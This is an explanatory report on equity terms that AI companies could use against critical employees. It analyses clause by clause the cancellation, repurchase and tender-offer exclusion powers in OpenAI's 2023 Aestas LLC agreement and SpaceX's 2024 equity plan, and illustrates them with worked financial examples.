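# Equity terms that AI companies could use against critics, and how auditors can find and limit them

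## How equity in a private company can be withheld or taken back

Equity compensation is pay in the form of an ownership stake in the employer, or a right whose value follows that stake. Start-ups use it to hire people they could not afford on salary alone, and at companies developing advanced AI it can be worth far more than the salary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity between them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of nearly $44 million each.

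Until a private company lists its shares, staff can usually sell theirs only with the company's consent. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is still unlisted, with a listing now expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The contracts that govern equity in a private company may also let the company cancel it, buy it back cheaply or exclude a holder from a sale, and the employment contract may not mention these powers. Such a power is an equity lever if the company could use it to punish criticism. Equity levers matter in AI because staff are often the only people outside management who know how a company tests and handles unreleased systems. A researcher who doubts those tests has a reason to stay quiet if the company could cancel or freeze several million dollars of their equity.

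### Why vested equity is not cash

Equity vests when its holder has earned it, by staying for an agreed time or meeting agreed conditions. Vesting gives the holder much less security in a private company, where selling shares requires permission, than in a listed company, where the holder can normally sell on any trading day.

Most startups require board approval for transfers of common stock, the class that staff usually hold, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Many add a right of first refusal, which lets the company buy the shares itself on the terms an outside buyer has offered. OpenAI (2025) warned in a public notice about unauthorized sales that any transfer of its equity without its written consent is void. The restriction also covers pledges, so a holder needs consent to use the equity as security for a loan. OpenAI added that a breach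 may invalidate the equity itself. Anthropic (2026) published a similar warning nine months before its listing. Its restriction was in its bylaws, the corporation's internal rules, and applied to both investors and staff.

Equity holders therefore get cash at a liquidity event: a sale of the company, a stock market listing or a tender offer. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares in private sales over five years. OpenAI completed at least eight such sales, and Anthropic held its first in May 2025. Wilson also notes that employees may owe tax on stock compensation before they can sell any of it to pay the bill.

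### Who sets the terms of a tender offer

In a private company, a tender offer is a sale that the company arranges or approves, in which chosen holders may sell equity to chosen buyers at a set price. US securities rules don't define the term, so courts look for several features. McKinnon's *What Are the Private Company Tender Offer Rules?* lists eight, including widespread solicitation of shareholders, firm terms and a limited time to decide. The buyer may be an outside investor or the company. In one 2026 sale, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

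The company controls most of the terms of a tender offer, no matter who pays for the shares. Its board or a board committee must authorize each offer, according to *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*, a guide by the law firm Carlton Fields. The company also decides who is eligible to sell, according to Morgan Stanley's *Helping Employees Navigate Some Financial Implications of a Tender Offer*. An outside investor cannot avoid this restriction by buying directly from an ineligible holder, because that transfer would also need the company's consent.

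Shareholders in listed companies have protections in tender offers that holders of private-company shares lack. Under the all-holders and best-price rules, which date from *Amendments to Tender Offer Rules* (1986) by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a buyer must make the offer to everyone who owns the class of security and pay every seller the highest price that any seller gets. If holders offer more shares than the buyer wants, the buyer must also cut everyone back in proportion. McKinnon points out that none of these requirements binds a private-company offer, so the parties can tailor price, participation and timing. Regulation 14E, a set of SEC rules that forbids fraud and sets a minimum offer period, still applies. But the federal tender rules don't require a private company to invite a critic to sell.

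In April 2026 SEC staff cut the minimum period for some tender offers from 20 business days to 10. Among other conditions, the buyer must be the company or its wholly owned subsidiary and must pay a fixed price in cash. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer expects the change to push more private sales into company-run programs (*SEC Order Permits Shorter Tender Offer Timelines*). A holder whom the company leaves out of a shortened offer has about two weeks to notice and object.

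### Options, share units and profit units

An option is a right to buy shares later at their price on the day of the grant, so its holder gains only if the shares rise. AVC's *You Got To Be In It To Win It*, an investor's blog post, says that employees who leave typically have 90 days to exercise their options, and warns that doing so can take a significant amount of money and raise tax problems. Someone who resigns may therefore have to spend savings on shares that the company will not let them sell.

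A restricted stock unit, or share unit, is a company's promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. The holder doesn't pay for the share but generally owes tax on its value when the company delivers it. Some private companies postpone this tax by making a liquidity event one of the conditions.

Owners of limited liability companies (LLCs) hold membership interests instead of shares. The National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO) describes the profits interest as the usual way to give staff a stake in an LLC. Despite its name, a profits interest generally pays its holder out of the growth in the company's value, not out of each year's profits. The holder becomes a partner for tax purposes on the day of the award and pays no exercise price, as Cohen & Buckmann's *Profits Interests 101* explains, and the economic terms can be tailored to each holder far more than those of ordinary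 options. Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI granted staff its own variety, the profit participation unit (PPU), which carried a share of future profits instead of ordinary stock.

Corporate law fills many gaps in the terms of common stock, but the terms of an LLC unit depend much more on the company's own contract. Two units with the same name at different companies may therefore have little in common, which is important for anyone looking for terms a company could use against critics.

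### From the offer letter to the governing document

The terms that let a company withhold or take back equity are rarely in the document that a new employee reads most closely. An offer letter typically gives a number of options or units and a vesting schedule, and states that the grant is subject to further documents. An award agreement then makes the grant to the individual employee. It usually incorporates by reference the terms of an equity plan (the board-adopted rules under which a corporation grants equity) or an LLC operating agreement (the contract that governs an LLC and the rights of its members). The plan or operating agreement tends to contain the definitions, the repurchase rights and the power to amend. Tender offers come years later and have their own documents.

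In a well-known example from 2011, Yee Lee, a former employee of the internet telephone company Skype, could not profit from vested options that he had believed were worth something. The investors who had bought Skype, led by the private equity firm Silver Lake, had secured a right to buy the shares back at the grant price, according to Om.co's *Skype's latest stock option mess*. Lee would have had to pay the same price to exercise his options, so he would have gained nothing. His option agreement did not set out this right, but made his shares "subject to the repurchase and other provisions in the Management Partnership agreement", a separate contract. Adams Drafting's *Two Contract-Language Lessons from the Skype Mess* reproduces this wording and criticizes it as unclear. Lee had signed the agreement when he joined, and *Skype's stock situation* (Primack, 2011) notes that his complaint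 was not a legal claim.

### The four levers

Powers over vested equity come in many wordings, but for the holder they have four effects:

1. Cancellation. The company extinguishes the equity and pays nothing for it.
2. Repurchase at a low price. The company uses a repurchase right to buy the equity for less than a willing buyer would pay.
3. Exclusion from a sale. The holder keeps the equity, but the company does not let them sell in a tender offer.
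4. Worse terms within a sale. The holder may sell, but under a lower cap, at a later date or with lower priority than others.

Of these methods, repurchase has the most developed practice. Asmar (2019) writes in *Private companies and employees* that companies usually pay fair market value to an employee they dismiss without Cause. Cause means the defined grounds, such as misconduct, on which a company may end employment or take equity on worse terms. After a dismissal for Cause, the price is often the lower of fair market value and what the employee paid. Companies differ on which of these prices they pay to people who resign. Employees who paid nothing for their share units would receive nothing in a repurchase at cost, which has the same effect as cancelling the units.

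A promise to pay "fair market value" protects holders less than it seems to. The board generally determines that value, Asmar notes, and only some senior executives negotiate a right to an independent appraisal. A company can also have several prices at once. The value in a staff sale is separate from the valuation in a funding round, as Fortune's *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (2025) explains, and the appraisal that a company commissions for tax purposes is another. Payment may also be delayed, and Perkins Coie's *What Is a Vested Share Repurchase Right, and Why Does It Matter?* describes a new trend of paying with a promissory note that runs for up to 10 years.

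Exclusion from a sale and worse terms are harder to see, because the holder's account still shows the same number of units afterwards. They also do not always harm the holder. Low priority makes no difference when buyers have enough money to buy everything offered, and in OpenAI's October 2025 sale staff sold less than the $10 billion-plus that the company had allowed. Anyone assessing such a term needs to know whether holders offered more than buyers would take.

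### Latent levers and ordinary purposes

A lever is latent if the company has the power but has not used it to punish criticism. Most levers are latent, as far as outsiders can tell, and most of the clauses behind them have respectable explanations.

Perkins Coie defends the standard right to repurchase shares after dismissal for Cause by arguing that nobody wants a person who committed a crime against the company to leave with a chunk of its equity. Asmar says companies may not want former employees to share in later growth or receive financial information. One argument in Fortune's *Defending Skype and private equity* (2011) was that a person who joins a competitor has a conflict of interest and should not keep profiting from a business he can now damage. Transfer restrictions help a company control who its owners are. Caps and priorities ration limited funds for buying shares. A company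 may choose to limit those funds, but the law may limit them too, since Delaware law, which governs many US corporations, lets a company buy back shares only out of surplus.

None of these purposes requires a power broad enough to use against a critic. For example, one plan might define Cause as fraud, theft or a felony conviction, while another adds "any conduct that the company, in its sole discretion, considers harmful to its interests". ("Sole discretion" lets one party decide without giving reasons or meeting a stated standard.) Both clauses would cover an embezzler, but only the broader one would plausibly cover an engineer who tells a journalist that a safety test was a sham. Even if the drafter never considered such a case, later managers could use the clause this way.

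### An illustrative example

Suppose a former employee holds 20,000 vested units when a tender offer opens at $210 a unit, making the holding worth 20,000 × $210 = $4.2 million. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that OpenAI equity was sold to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a unit in December 2024, and that eligible former staff could be sure of selling at least $2 million in that sale. This example uses the $210 as its price and the $2 million as the cap below. The holder, the $63 repurchase value and the tax bill are invented.

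Suppose the units were worth $100 each when the holder received them, and the holder paid 40% tax on that value, or $800,000 (20,000 × $100 × 0.4). The last column subtracts this tax from the cash, ignoring further tax on the sale and any relief for a loss.

| What the company does | Cash now | What the holder keeps | Cash now, less tax already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows a full sale | $4.2 million | Nothing | $3.4 million |
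| Cancels the units | $0 | Nothing | −$800,000 |
| Repurchases at $63 a unit | $1.26 million | Nothing | $460,000 |
| Excludes the holder from the sale | $0 | 20,000 units of uncertain value | −$800,000 |
| Caps the holder's sales at $2 million | About $2 million | About 10,477 units, worth $2.2 million at the tender price | About $1.2 million |

On the day of a sale, a holder who is excluded from it receives the same cash as one whose equity is cancelled, but the excluded holder may still be able to sell later. If they later sell at $420 a unit, the exclusion gains them $4.2 million. If they sell at $105, it costs them $2.1 million, and if no later sale ever comes, they get nothing for their equity. A listing normally lets holders sell without the company's invitation, and repurchase rights typically expire at that point too, according to Asmar. Exclusion is therefore a much heavier threat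 at a company with no plans to list than at one a few months from listing.

Employees who have already paid tax on their equity lose savings as well as a gain if the company takes it back, but not every holder will have paid. As Asmar explains, US tax law treats a company's right to buy equity below market value after a resignation as a substantial risk of forfeiture, and the employee generally owes no tax until that risk lapses. However, an employee who files a Section 83(b) election within 30 days of acquiring the equity pays tax on its value at once, so that later growth qualifies for the lower capital gains rate. When the equity was already valuable at that point, this employee has the most cash at stake if the company uses its repurchase right.

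## OpenAI's 2023 LLC agreement, clause by clause

All four levers appear in Aestas (2023), the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC, the company through which OpenAI's staff held their PPUs. The agreement is dated April 10, 2023. The news site Vox published part of it in May 2024, after obtaining hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

The text is almost certainly genuine. In its answer to a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) admitted that Aestas, LLC dates from September 2018 and that a companion, Aestas Management Company, dates from February 2023, two months before the agreement. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) quotes a provision from OpenAI's earlier equity documents that matches section 7.8(g) of the published text word for word.

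PPU holders could receive a share of profits up to a fixed cap, as OpenAI explained in the same court filing, and any profit left over went to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The agreement opens with a warning that the company may never make a profit, and that it may reinvest all its cash flow without any obligation to members. Selling units was therefore the realistic way for staff to get cash.

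"The Company" in the agreement means Aestas. Its manager was another OpenAI entity, OpenAI GP, L.L.C., and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed for the manager. He also signed for the members, because OpenAI GP was their attorney-in-fact (an agent with authority to sign for someone else), so an employee who kept only the papers they had signed themselves might not have had a copy of these terms.

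### Selling and leaving: sections 7.2 to 7.4

Under section 7.2, a member could not transfer any part of an interest, "directly or indirectly", without the company's prior consent. The restriction covered the economic benefits of the units as well as the units themselves, so a private deal to pass future proceeds to a buyer also needed consent. The clause sets no standard for giving or refusing consent. Section 7.1 lists transfers that were void even with consent, such as one that would leave Aestas with more than 2,000 holders of record. Most of that list concerns securities, tax and pension rules, and a lawyer would expect to find it in any agreement of this type.

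Members also could not leave Aestas and take their money out whenever they wanted, since section 7.3(a) made withdrawal subject to the company's "sole and absolute discretion". But the company could require a member to withdraw on any of six grounds in section 7.3(b). The last column below shows which of these grounds also let the company cancel the person's vested units under section 7.5(d).

| Ground for required withdrawal | Could the company then cancel vested units under 7.5(d)? |
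|---|---|
| (1) Neither the member nor the member's "Family Affiliates" still work for OpenAI | No |
| (2) The company finds in good faith that continued membership would be "materially adverse" to it or its affiliates, or Cause exists | Yes |
| (3) The member used or disclosed information in breach of section 6.9 | No |
| (4) Membership would break the law or create serious legal, tax or regulatory burdens | No |
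| (5) The member joined improperly or gave false assurances on joining | Yes |
| (6) More than 10 people have a stake in the member's interest | Yes |

The employment ground covered anyone who stopped working for OpenAI, whether they resigned or OpenAI dismissed them. The agreement said the company "may require" withdrawal, so it was not automatic. Only the ground about legal burdens obliged the company to consult the member first and allow time to fix the problem. The published pages give no such right to a member whose membership the company considered materially adverse.

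Under section 7.4, the former member became an "assignee", who kept the economic share but had none of a member's other rights. The company owed no payment for the change. Unvested units lapsed, but vested units continued to earn their share of any profits if the holder satisfied section 7.5.

Section 7.8(d) also removed an assignee's right to see the company's books. Once a year, they could pay an independent accounting firm to check whether they had received every payout due to them. The firm could answer only that question and could not show them the accounts.

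### Two ways to lose vested units: section 7.5

Section 7.5(c) applied to everyone who withdrew, for any reason. They had 60 days to sign a general release, which waives legal claims against the company. If they did not, their units were "cancelled and reduced to zero", effective from the day of withdrawal. The same rule applied to the estate of a member who died.

The clause makes no exception for vested units. A separate provision, 7.5(a)(iv), protects any part of an interest that is outside the member's "Vesting Interest". That protection might cover units someone had bought outright. But ordinary staff grants vested over four years, so they seem to have been part of the Vesting Interest even after they had fully vested.

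Companies often offer departing staff severance pay in return for a release. Under this agreement, a person who signed a release received only the right to keep equity they had already earned. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so the company decided what it contained. However, the release could not reduce the person's right to indemnification (having the company cover certain legal costs), their right to certain overdue payouts, or their rights over anything done after they withdrew.

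It is unclear whether this allowed OpenAI to require a promise not to disparage the company along with the release, as its exit papers did for a time. The phrase "form and substance" is broad, and none of the three limits mentions speech, which supports the practice. But a release gives up claims about the past, while a promise not to criticize restricts future conduct, and a contract that calls for one does not obviously call for the other. A departing employee could have made this argument, but only with all their vested units at stake and a 60-day deadline running.

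Section 7.5(d) was harsher because signing a release did not protect a person's units. If the company had removed someone on grounds marked "Yes" in the table, it could cancel all their units at its "sole and absolute discretion" and backdate the cancellation to the act or omission that led to the removal.

Under both clauses, the person had to return any distributions (payouts from the company) they had received after the effective date. If the company had distributed property instead of cash, they owed its value on the day of distribution. They could hand the property back, but it counted only for its value on the day of return, and they had to pay any shortfall in cash. A person could therefore lose their units and also owe Aestas money.

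### Forced redemption and tender offers: sections 7.8(g) and 7.9

Section 7.8(g) let the company redeem an assignee's interest "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion" by paying fair market value in cash. This gave the company a call option (a right to buy), but the assignee had no matching right to sell.

The option to redeem equity is valuable even at a fair price, because the company chooses when to use it. If a funding round doubles the price six months after a redemption, the former holder has missed a gain as large as the payment they received. The redemption could still be welcome to a holder who badly wanted cash. OpenAI promised in June 2024 not to enforce this provision.

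Section 7.9, on tender offers, said that fully vested units "may be eligible" for sale. The manager decided how many units holders could sell, when, at what price, and which holders and buyers could take part. The section's published text does not require the manager to treat holders alike or give reasons. It also has no good-faith test, although the clause on materially adverse membership does. This was the easiest power in the agreement to use against a critic, because the manager could simply exclude them from a tender offer.

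### One critic's path through the clauses

The holder in the earlier example has 20,000 vested units, worth $4.2 million at $210 each. Suppose she is an engineer who resigns on March 1, exactly 30 months after receiving 32,000 units. Under the standard schedule in section 7.5(b), a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in equal monthly steps over the next three years. By the time she resigns, 25% + (18/36 × 75%) = 62.5% of her grant has vested, or 20,000 units.

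On March 1 the company requires her to withdraw because she no longer works for OpenAI. She loses her 12,000 unvested units and receives no payment for the rest. She has until April 30 to sign a release. If the company's version includes a promise never to criticize OpenAI, she must make that promise to keep her $4.2 million.

Suppose the release contains no such promise and she signs it. In July she tells a journalist that a safety test was a sham. The company can leave her out of the next tender offer under 7.9, and if she finds her own buyer, it can refuse consent under 7.2. It can do this for years. Or it can buy her out under 7.8(g) whenever it chooses, and she will have no access to the books to check the price.

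On the published wording, the company probably could not cancel her 20,000 units outright in July. Section 7.5(d) applies to people whom the company removed on particular grounds, and it removed her simply because she had left her job. But the company did not have to remove her in March. If it had left her as a member, it could have waited for the interview, found her membership materially adverse, and then canceled all her units. Waiting would have meant a later release, because the 60 days start only at withdrawal.

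If she had spoken to the journalist in January, while still employed, the company could have relied on the "materially adverse" ground immediately, because that ground doesn't require the person to have left OpenAI. A cancellation would then have dated from January, and she would have had to repay any distributions since.

### Could any dismissed employee lose everything?

Vox described OpenAI's authority to claw back equity or block its sale as near-arbitrary. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* reported that the document suggests OpenAI could take former employees' equity. A stronger summary is that any employee OpenAI dismissed could lose all their equity.

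The stronger summary is wrong about section 7.5(d). Dismissal alone satisfies only the employment ground, which does not lead to cancellation under that clause. An employee who was laid off in a reorganization and signed the release would have kept their vested units, but would still have faced forced redemption and exclusion from sales.

Oddly, the ground about misuse of information does not lead to cancellation under 7.5(d) either, so the company could not have used that clause to cancel a leaker's units on this ground alone. It seems to have had little reason to rely only on misuse, though, because it could describe the same leak as materially adverse or as Cause.

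The main question is how far the "materially adverse" ground extends. A company could plausibly argue that public criticism from a respected engineer drives away customers and draws regulators' attention, and that both are adverse to its interests. The standard is good faith, which suggests that the company only had to believe this honestly, even if a neutral observer would disagree. The drafters used a different phrase, "reasonable discretion", for the ground about legal burdens.

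The critic's best reply is that the test requires the person's "continued undiminished membership" in Aestas to be harmful. The engineer's interview does the same damage whether or not she owns units, so the company would need to explain how taking her equity solves the problem. Read this way, the clause fits a member who works for a competitor and can see the company's accounts, but it does not fit most critics. No public ruling has tested either reading of this agreement.

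The summary is too broad about dismissal but too narrow in other ways. People who resigned faced the same 60-day deadline as people who were fired, and the company could use the "materially adverse" ground against current employees. More accurately, anyone who withdrew could lose everything by not signing, and any member could lose everything if the company made a good-faith finding against them.

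### Why staff feared a price of $0

Some former staff worried that OpenAI could redeem their units at "fair market value" and still pay them nothing. Each time they received units, they had sent the US tax authority a document that put the grant's fair market value at $0, according to CNBC, which viewed a copy. If the same figure applied at redemption, the company could take units worth millions for free.

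The filing sounds like a Section 83(b) election, although CNBC does not name the form. A value of $0 would be normal for a profits interest on the day of the grant, before there is any growth to share, but it does not indicate what the interest will be worth later. For example, a company might be worth $30 billion when it grants a unit that shares only in value above that level. The unit would receive nothing if the company closed and paid out its assets that day, so $0 is the correct valuation. If the company is worth $90 billion three years later, the same unit has a claim on part of the $60 billion of growth, and investors will pay for it.

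The wording of the agreement also suggests a price above $0. The company could redeem "at any time" for the value of the interest, which most naturally means its value at the time of redemption. Section 7.5 measures the fair market value of distributed property "as of the time of distribution", so the drafters evidently did not treat fair market value as fixed on the day of the grant. A recent tender price, such as the $210 in December 2024, would also weaken any claim by the company that the units were worthless.

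A low price was a more realistic danger. The definition of Fair Market Value is not among the published pages, and it might have let the company choose the valuation method. A company could, for example, apply a large discount because holders cannot sell their units freely, even though its own transfer restrictions are the reason. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never canceled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0. That statement does not rule out forced sales at a price above zero. Cancellation under section 7.5 also let the company pay nothing without valuing the units.

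### What the published pages leave out

The public copy consists of the opening page, pages 45 to 53 and the signature page. It has no definition of "Cause", so readers cannot tell whether the term meant fraud and theft or something much wider. "Affiliates" and "Vesting Interest" are also undefined. Section 6.9, on the use and disclosure of information, is missing, as is any provision on amendments or disputes. A missing section could widen the powers described above or narrow them, e.g. by requiring the company to act reasonably throughout.

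Members sold their units in a tender offer by selling "corresponding units" in Aestas Management Company, which had its own agreement. Several sections of the Aestas agreement apply individually to the people who hold units through the management company. The management company's agreement is not public and may have added further restrictions.

Even a complete copy of the agreement would show only what OpenAI could do. Business Insider reported that Altman's signature was on the April 2023 document, along with his statement that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and his claim that he hadn't known what was happening. The signature is good evidence that he approved the agreement, but weak evidence that he had read section 7.5(c), because chief executives sign many long documents written by lawyers. It also doesn't show that anyone planned to use the clause against critics.

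Discretion over redemption and tender offers, as in sections 7.8(g) and 7.9, is common, but canceling earned equity because its owner will not sign a release is much harder to explain as routine. Two lawyers who spoke to the press seem to disagree about how unusual the terms were, but they were discussing different powers and may both be right. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", a comment Business Insider repeated. Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases of their equity.

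### After the October 2025 restructuring

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that replaced the LLC behind these units with a corporation. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) describes the change as a recapitalization of the for-profit LLC into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. All equity holders in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, own the same type of traditional stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and investors together held 47% of that stock when the restructuring closed.

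OpenAI's page does not mention PPUs by name. The plainest account of what happened to them is in *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI*, a brochure for OpenAI staff from the wealth adviser Aspiriant. It states that the recapitalization converted PPUs into common stock and that newer grants are often restricted stock units. The brochure is marketing material, but the firm advises OpenAI employees and would have little reason to get this wrong. The brochure also lists eligibility rules for tender offers among the features of OpenAI equity, so the company apparently still decides who may sell.

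Much less is known about the new stock's terms. *Built to benefit everyone*, the announcement by OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), covers the nonprofit's stake and charitable plans but not staff equity. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) reviewed the transaction for more than a year, but her stated concern was the nonprofit's interests. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post by an incorporation service, reports that the new certificate of incorporation has several classes of stock and some restrictions on ownership. This need not contradict OpenAI's statement about a single type of stock, because classes can differ in voting rights while sharing equally in the company's value.

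The certificate is unlikely to show whether OpenAI still has terms like those in sections 7.5(c) and 7.8(g). In a corporation, such terms would normally be in the equity plan or the award agreements, and OpenAI has published neither. The move to stock does not rule them out. It is also unclear whether OpenAI revised the Aestas agreement, as it had promised in June 2024, before the restructuring.

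OpenAI's $7 billion purchase of shares from current and former employees in August 2026 gives some indication of its practice. Former staff were able to sell at the same $852 billion valuation as OpenAI's latest funding round, according to a Chinese business news report, 第一财经's *OpenAI回购70亿美元员工股份* (2026). Whether the company left anyone out is not public.

A stock market listing would probably reveal what the current documents contain, since companies that list in the US normally have to publish their main equity plans with the registration filing. OpenAI submitted its filing confidentially in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but Altman has since said the company will not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Until it does, staff who want to know whether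 the 2023 powers survived have to check their own grant documents.

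## Share plans at SpaceX and other AI developers

The most detailed public example of the same powers in a corporation's equity plan comes from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX merged in early 2026 with xAI, which develops the Grok models. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, June 2026) described SpaceX as xAI's owner.

The papers for SpaceX's stock market listing include its *2024 Equity Incentive Plan*, which the board adopted in December 2024, and its standard award agreements for options and share units. The plan covers employees of majority-owned subsidiaries, so researchers at xAI can receive awards under it. Equity that xAI granted before the merger may have other terms.

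### What the board can decide alone

Section 2(b)(i) lets the board decide the fair market value of the shares and set the terms of each award, which "need not be identical". Two engineers with the same number of options could therefore have different repurchase terms.

The board must follow US tax rules when it values the shares, and the option agreement includes a warning that an option priced below fair market value loses an important tax exemption. Within those rules, a low valuation helps staff when they receive options, because it lowers the exercise price, but hurts them if the company later buys their shares back. The board therefore has a defensible reason to keep the valuation low, even when doing so also saves the company money as a buyer.

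Under section 2(b)(viii), the board needs a holder's written consent to amend an existing award in a way that impairs the holder's rights. But an amendment doesn't count as impairing those rights if the board decides, "in its sole discretion", that the amendment, taken as a whole, does not materially impair them. Suppose one amendment doubles the period in which the board can buy back shares and also gives departing staff an extra month to exercise their options. The board could decide that the second change makes up for the first, and adopt both without asking holders for consent.

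The option agreement gives the holder stronger protection. It requires written consent to any amendment that adversely affects the holder, and does not let the board decide otherwise. However, it states that the plan prevails if the two documents conflict.

Under section 2(e), decisions that the board makes in good faith "will not be subject to review by any person". To challenge one, a holder would have to show bad faith, for example with an email in which a director proposes to punish the holder. Section 13 sends claims about the plan to binding arbitration, under a separate agreement whose title includes "Class Action Waiver". Holders with the same complaint apparently cannot bring it as a group, and outsiders may never hear of it.

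### What counts as Cause

The harshest terms apply to people whom SpaceX dismisses for Cause. Section 14(d) of the plan lists six grounds for Cause, which apply unless the person has a written agreement that defines the term. The table applies these grounds to the engineer from the earlier examples, who tells a journalist that a safety test was a sham.

| Ground in section 14(d) | Could it cover the engineer? |
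|---|---|
| A felony, or a crime involving fraud, dishonesty or moral turpitude | No |
| Fraud or an "act of dishonesty against the Company", including an attempt | Yes, if the company decides that her account is false |
| An intentional, material breach of an agreement with the company or of a statutory duty | Yes, if she broke a confidentiality agreement |
| Unauthorized use or disclosure of confidential information | Yes, if the test was confidential |
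| A material violation or willful disregard of any company policy | Yes, if a policy bars staff from talking to the press |
| Gross misconduct | Possibly, since the plan does not define it |

The confidentiality ground is the easiest to use because even a minor breach qualifies. Both award agreements refer to a separate confidentiality agreement, so many staff have probably signed one. The definition makes no exception for people who report a danger or a crime, although the law may protect some of them.

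The plan lets the company decide "in its sole discretion" whether a dismissal was for Cause. The clause does not mention good faith or require the board to be involved. A finding of Cause under the plan has no effect for any other purpose, so the company could cancel someone's options for Cause without having to take the same position in a dispute over severance pay.

The plan's definition of Cause is narrower in one way than the "materially adverse" ground in OpenAI's Aestas agreement, because it requires a dismissal and the Aestas ground did not. An engineer who resigns on good terms and speaks out a year later has not been dismissed. But the plan sets no deadline for deciding whether there was Cause, so a company that discovered a leak after a resignation might try to reclassify the departure.

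### Options and shares after someone leaves

Section 5(k) ends all of a person's options, vested or not, on the day SpaceX dismisses them for Cause. People who leave for most other reasons have 60 days to exercise, a month less than the typical period.

To exercise an option, the holder must also deliver "any other documents" that the company requires. This most naturally means routine paperwork, such as the voting proxy mentioned in the option agreement. But a company could try to include a general release or a promise not to criticize it, and a former employee would have little time to argue.

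Both award agreements give SpaceX the right to repurchase vested shares. For six months after a holder leaves, whatever the reason, SpaceX may buy back any shares that came from the 2024 plan. It pays their fair market value on the day it gives notice, or $0 if it dismissed the holder for Cause.

The $0 price conflicts with the plan. Under Section 8(l), the repurchase price for vested shares "will be" their fair market value, with no exception for Cause. Since the plan prevails over the award agreements, a dismissed employee has a strong argument that SpaceX must pay fair market value.

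SpaceX could reply that section 8(l) also says the award agreement will specify the terms of any repurchase right, and that price is one of those terms. That argument is hard to reconcile with a sentence that states the price outright. The company could also cite section 2(b)(ii), which lets the board interpret the plan and correct inconsistencies. This reply looks weak, because the board's powers under section 2(b) are "subject to, and within the limitations of, the express provisions of the Plan". Still, the holder would have to win the dispute in arbitration, possibly after the company had already taken the shares.

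Section 8(l) also requires the company to wait at least six months after delivering a share before buying it back, unless the board provides otherwise. If someone exercises options a month after leaving, the six-month repurchase period will end before this wait does. But the award agreements let the company extend the repurchase period where accounting rules require it, so this protection is uncertain.

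### Selling shares before a listing

Anyone who keeps their shares needs written consent, authorized by the board, to sell them. The award agreements also list transfers that SpaceX does not intend to approve:

- sales to competitors, to non-US buyers or to anyone the company considers "unfriendly"
- sales through a broker, or with the help of an online trading site or message board
- sales of only part of a person's holding, or to more than one buyer

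A holder with $1 million of shares who needs $100,000 would therefore have to find one private buyer for the whole holding. Even if the company consented to the sale, it could use its right of first refusal to buy the shares itself in place of that buyer.

These restrictions apply to all the common stock a person owns, including shares from earlier plans. The notice with each new award states this in capital letters and gives the employee 30 days to accept before the award expires. An employee whose older shares have less restrictive terms would give up those terms by accepting a new award.

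Someone who breaks the transfer rules can lose far more shares than they tried to transfer. An attempted transfer without consent is void and, "at the Company's discretion", leads to forfeiture of the person's shares. "Shares" in this part of the agreement means all the company stock they hold, so someone with thousands of shares who pledged 50 as security for a loan could, on the literal wording, lose them all. The power applies to former staff, has no time limit and doesn't depend on Cause. The rule has an ordinary purpose, which is to prevent unauthorized sales, but the company could also overlook most breaches and enforce it against a critic.

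If the whole company is sold, section 9(c) lets the board cancel unexercised options, even vested ones, without paying for them. It also lets the board treat participants differently. Under section 7(c), the company has no duty to warn a holder that an award is about to end.

### TechCrunch's report and the filings

In 2024, before SpaceX adopted this plan, the technology news site TechCrunch reported on the company's share terms, citing internal documents and interviews with former staff. Under the terms in the documents, SpaceX could buy back vested shares within six months after someone left, and pay $0 if it had dismissed them for cause. It could also ban current and former employees from taking part in tender offers, for reasons including "an act of dishonesty against the company" and violations of written policies.

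The filed award agreements confirm the first two terms for awards under the December 2024 plan. They do not show what earlier agreements contained, but the close match is good evidence that TechCrunch described its documents accurately.

The filings do not confirm the reported ban on selling in tender offers, since neither the plan nor the award agreements mention tender offers. The reported grounds for a ban resemble two grounds in the filed definition of Cause, so SpaceX may have used similar wording in both places. If so, the ban was still broader than the Cause terms in one respect, because it could apply to people the company had never dismissed.

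Exclusion was a serious threat because staff had no regular way to sell shares except to SpaceX, which generally bought them twice a year. One former employee told TechCrunch that a ban "effectively zeros out your shares, at least for a long time", even for people who had paid thousands in tax on them. The filings help explain how staff could owe tax before they could sell. SpaceX's share units vest with time alone, without waiting for a liquidity event, and the company may demand the tax in cash before it delivers the shares.

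Another former employee said that staff often did not know about the "dishonesty" condition when they first signed up on the platform that manages their equity. TechCrunch also quoted a claim that SpaceX pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, "either with a carrot, or a stick if they have one". The plan and award agreements contain no non-disparagement clause, but a company would normally put one in a separate exit agreement. SpaceX did not respond to TechCrunch's requests for comment.

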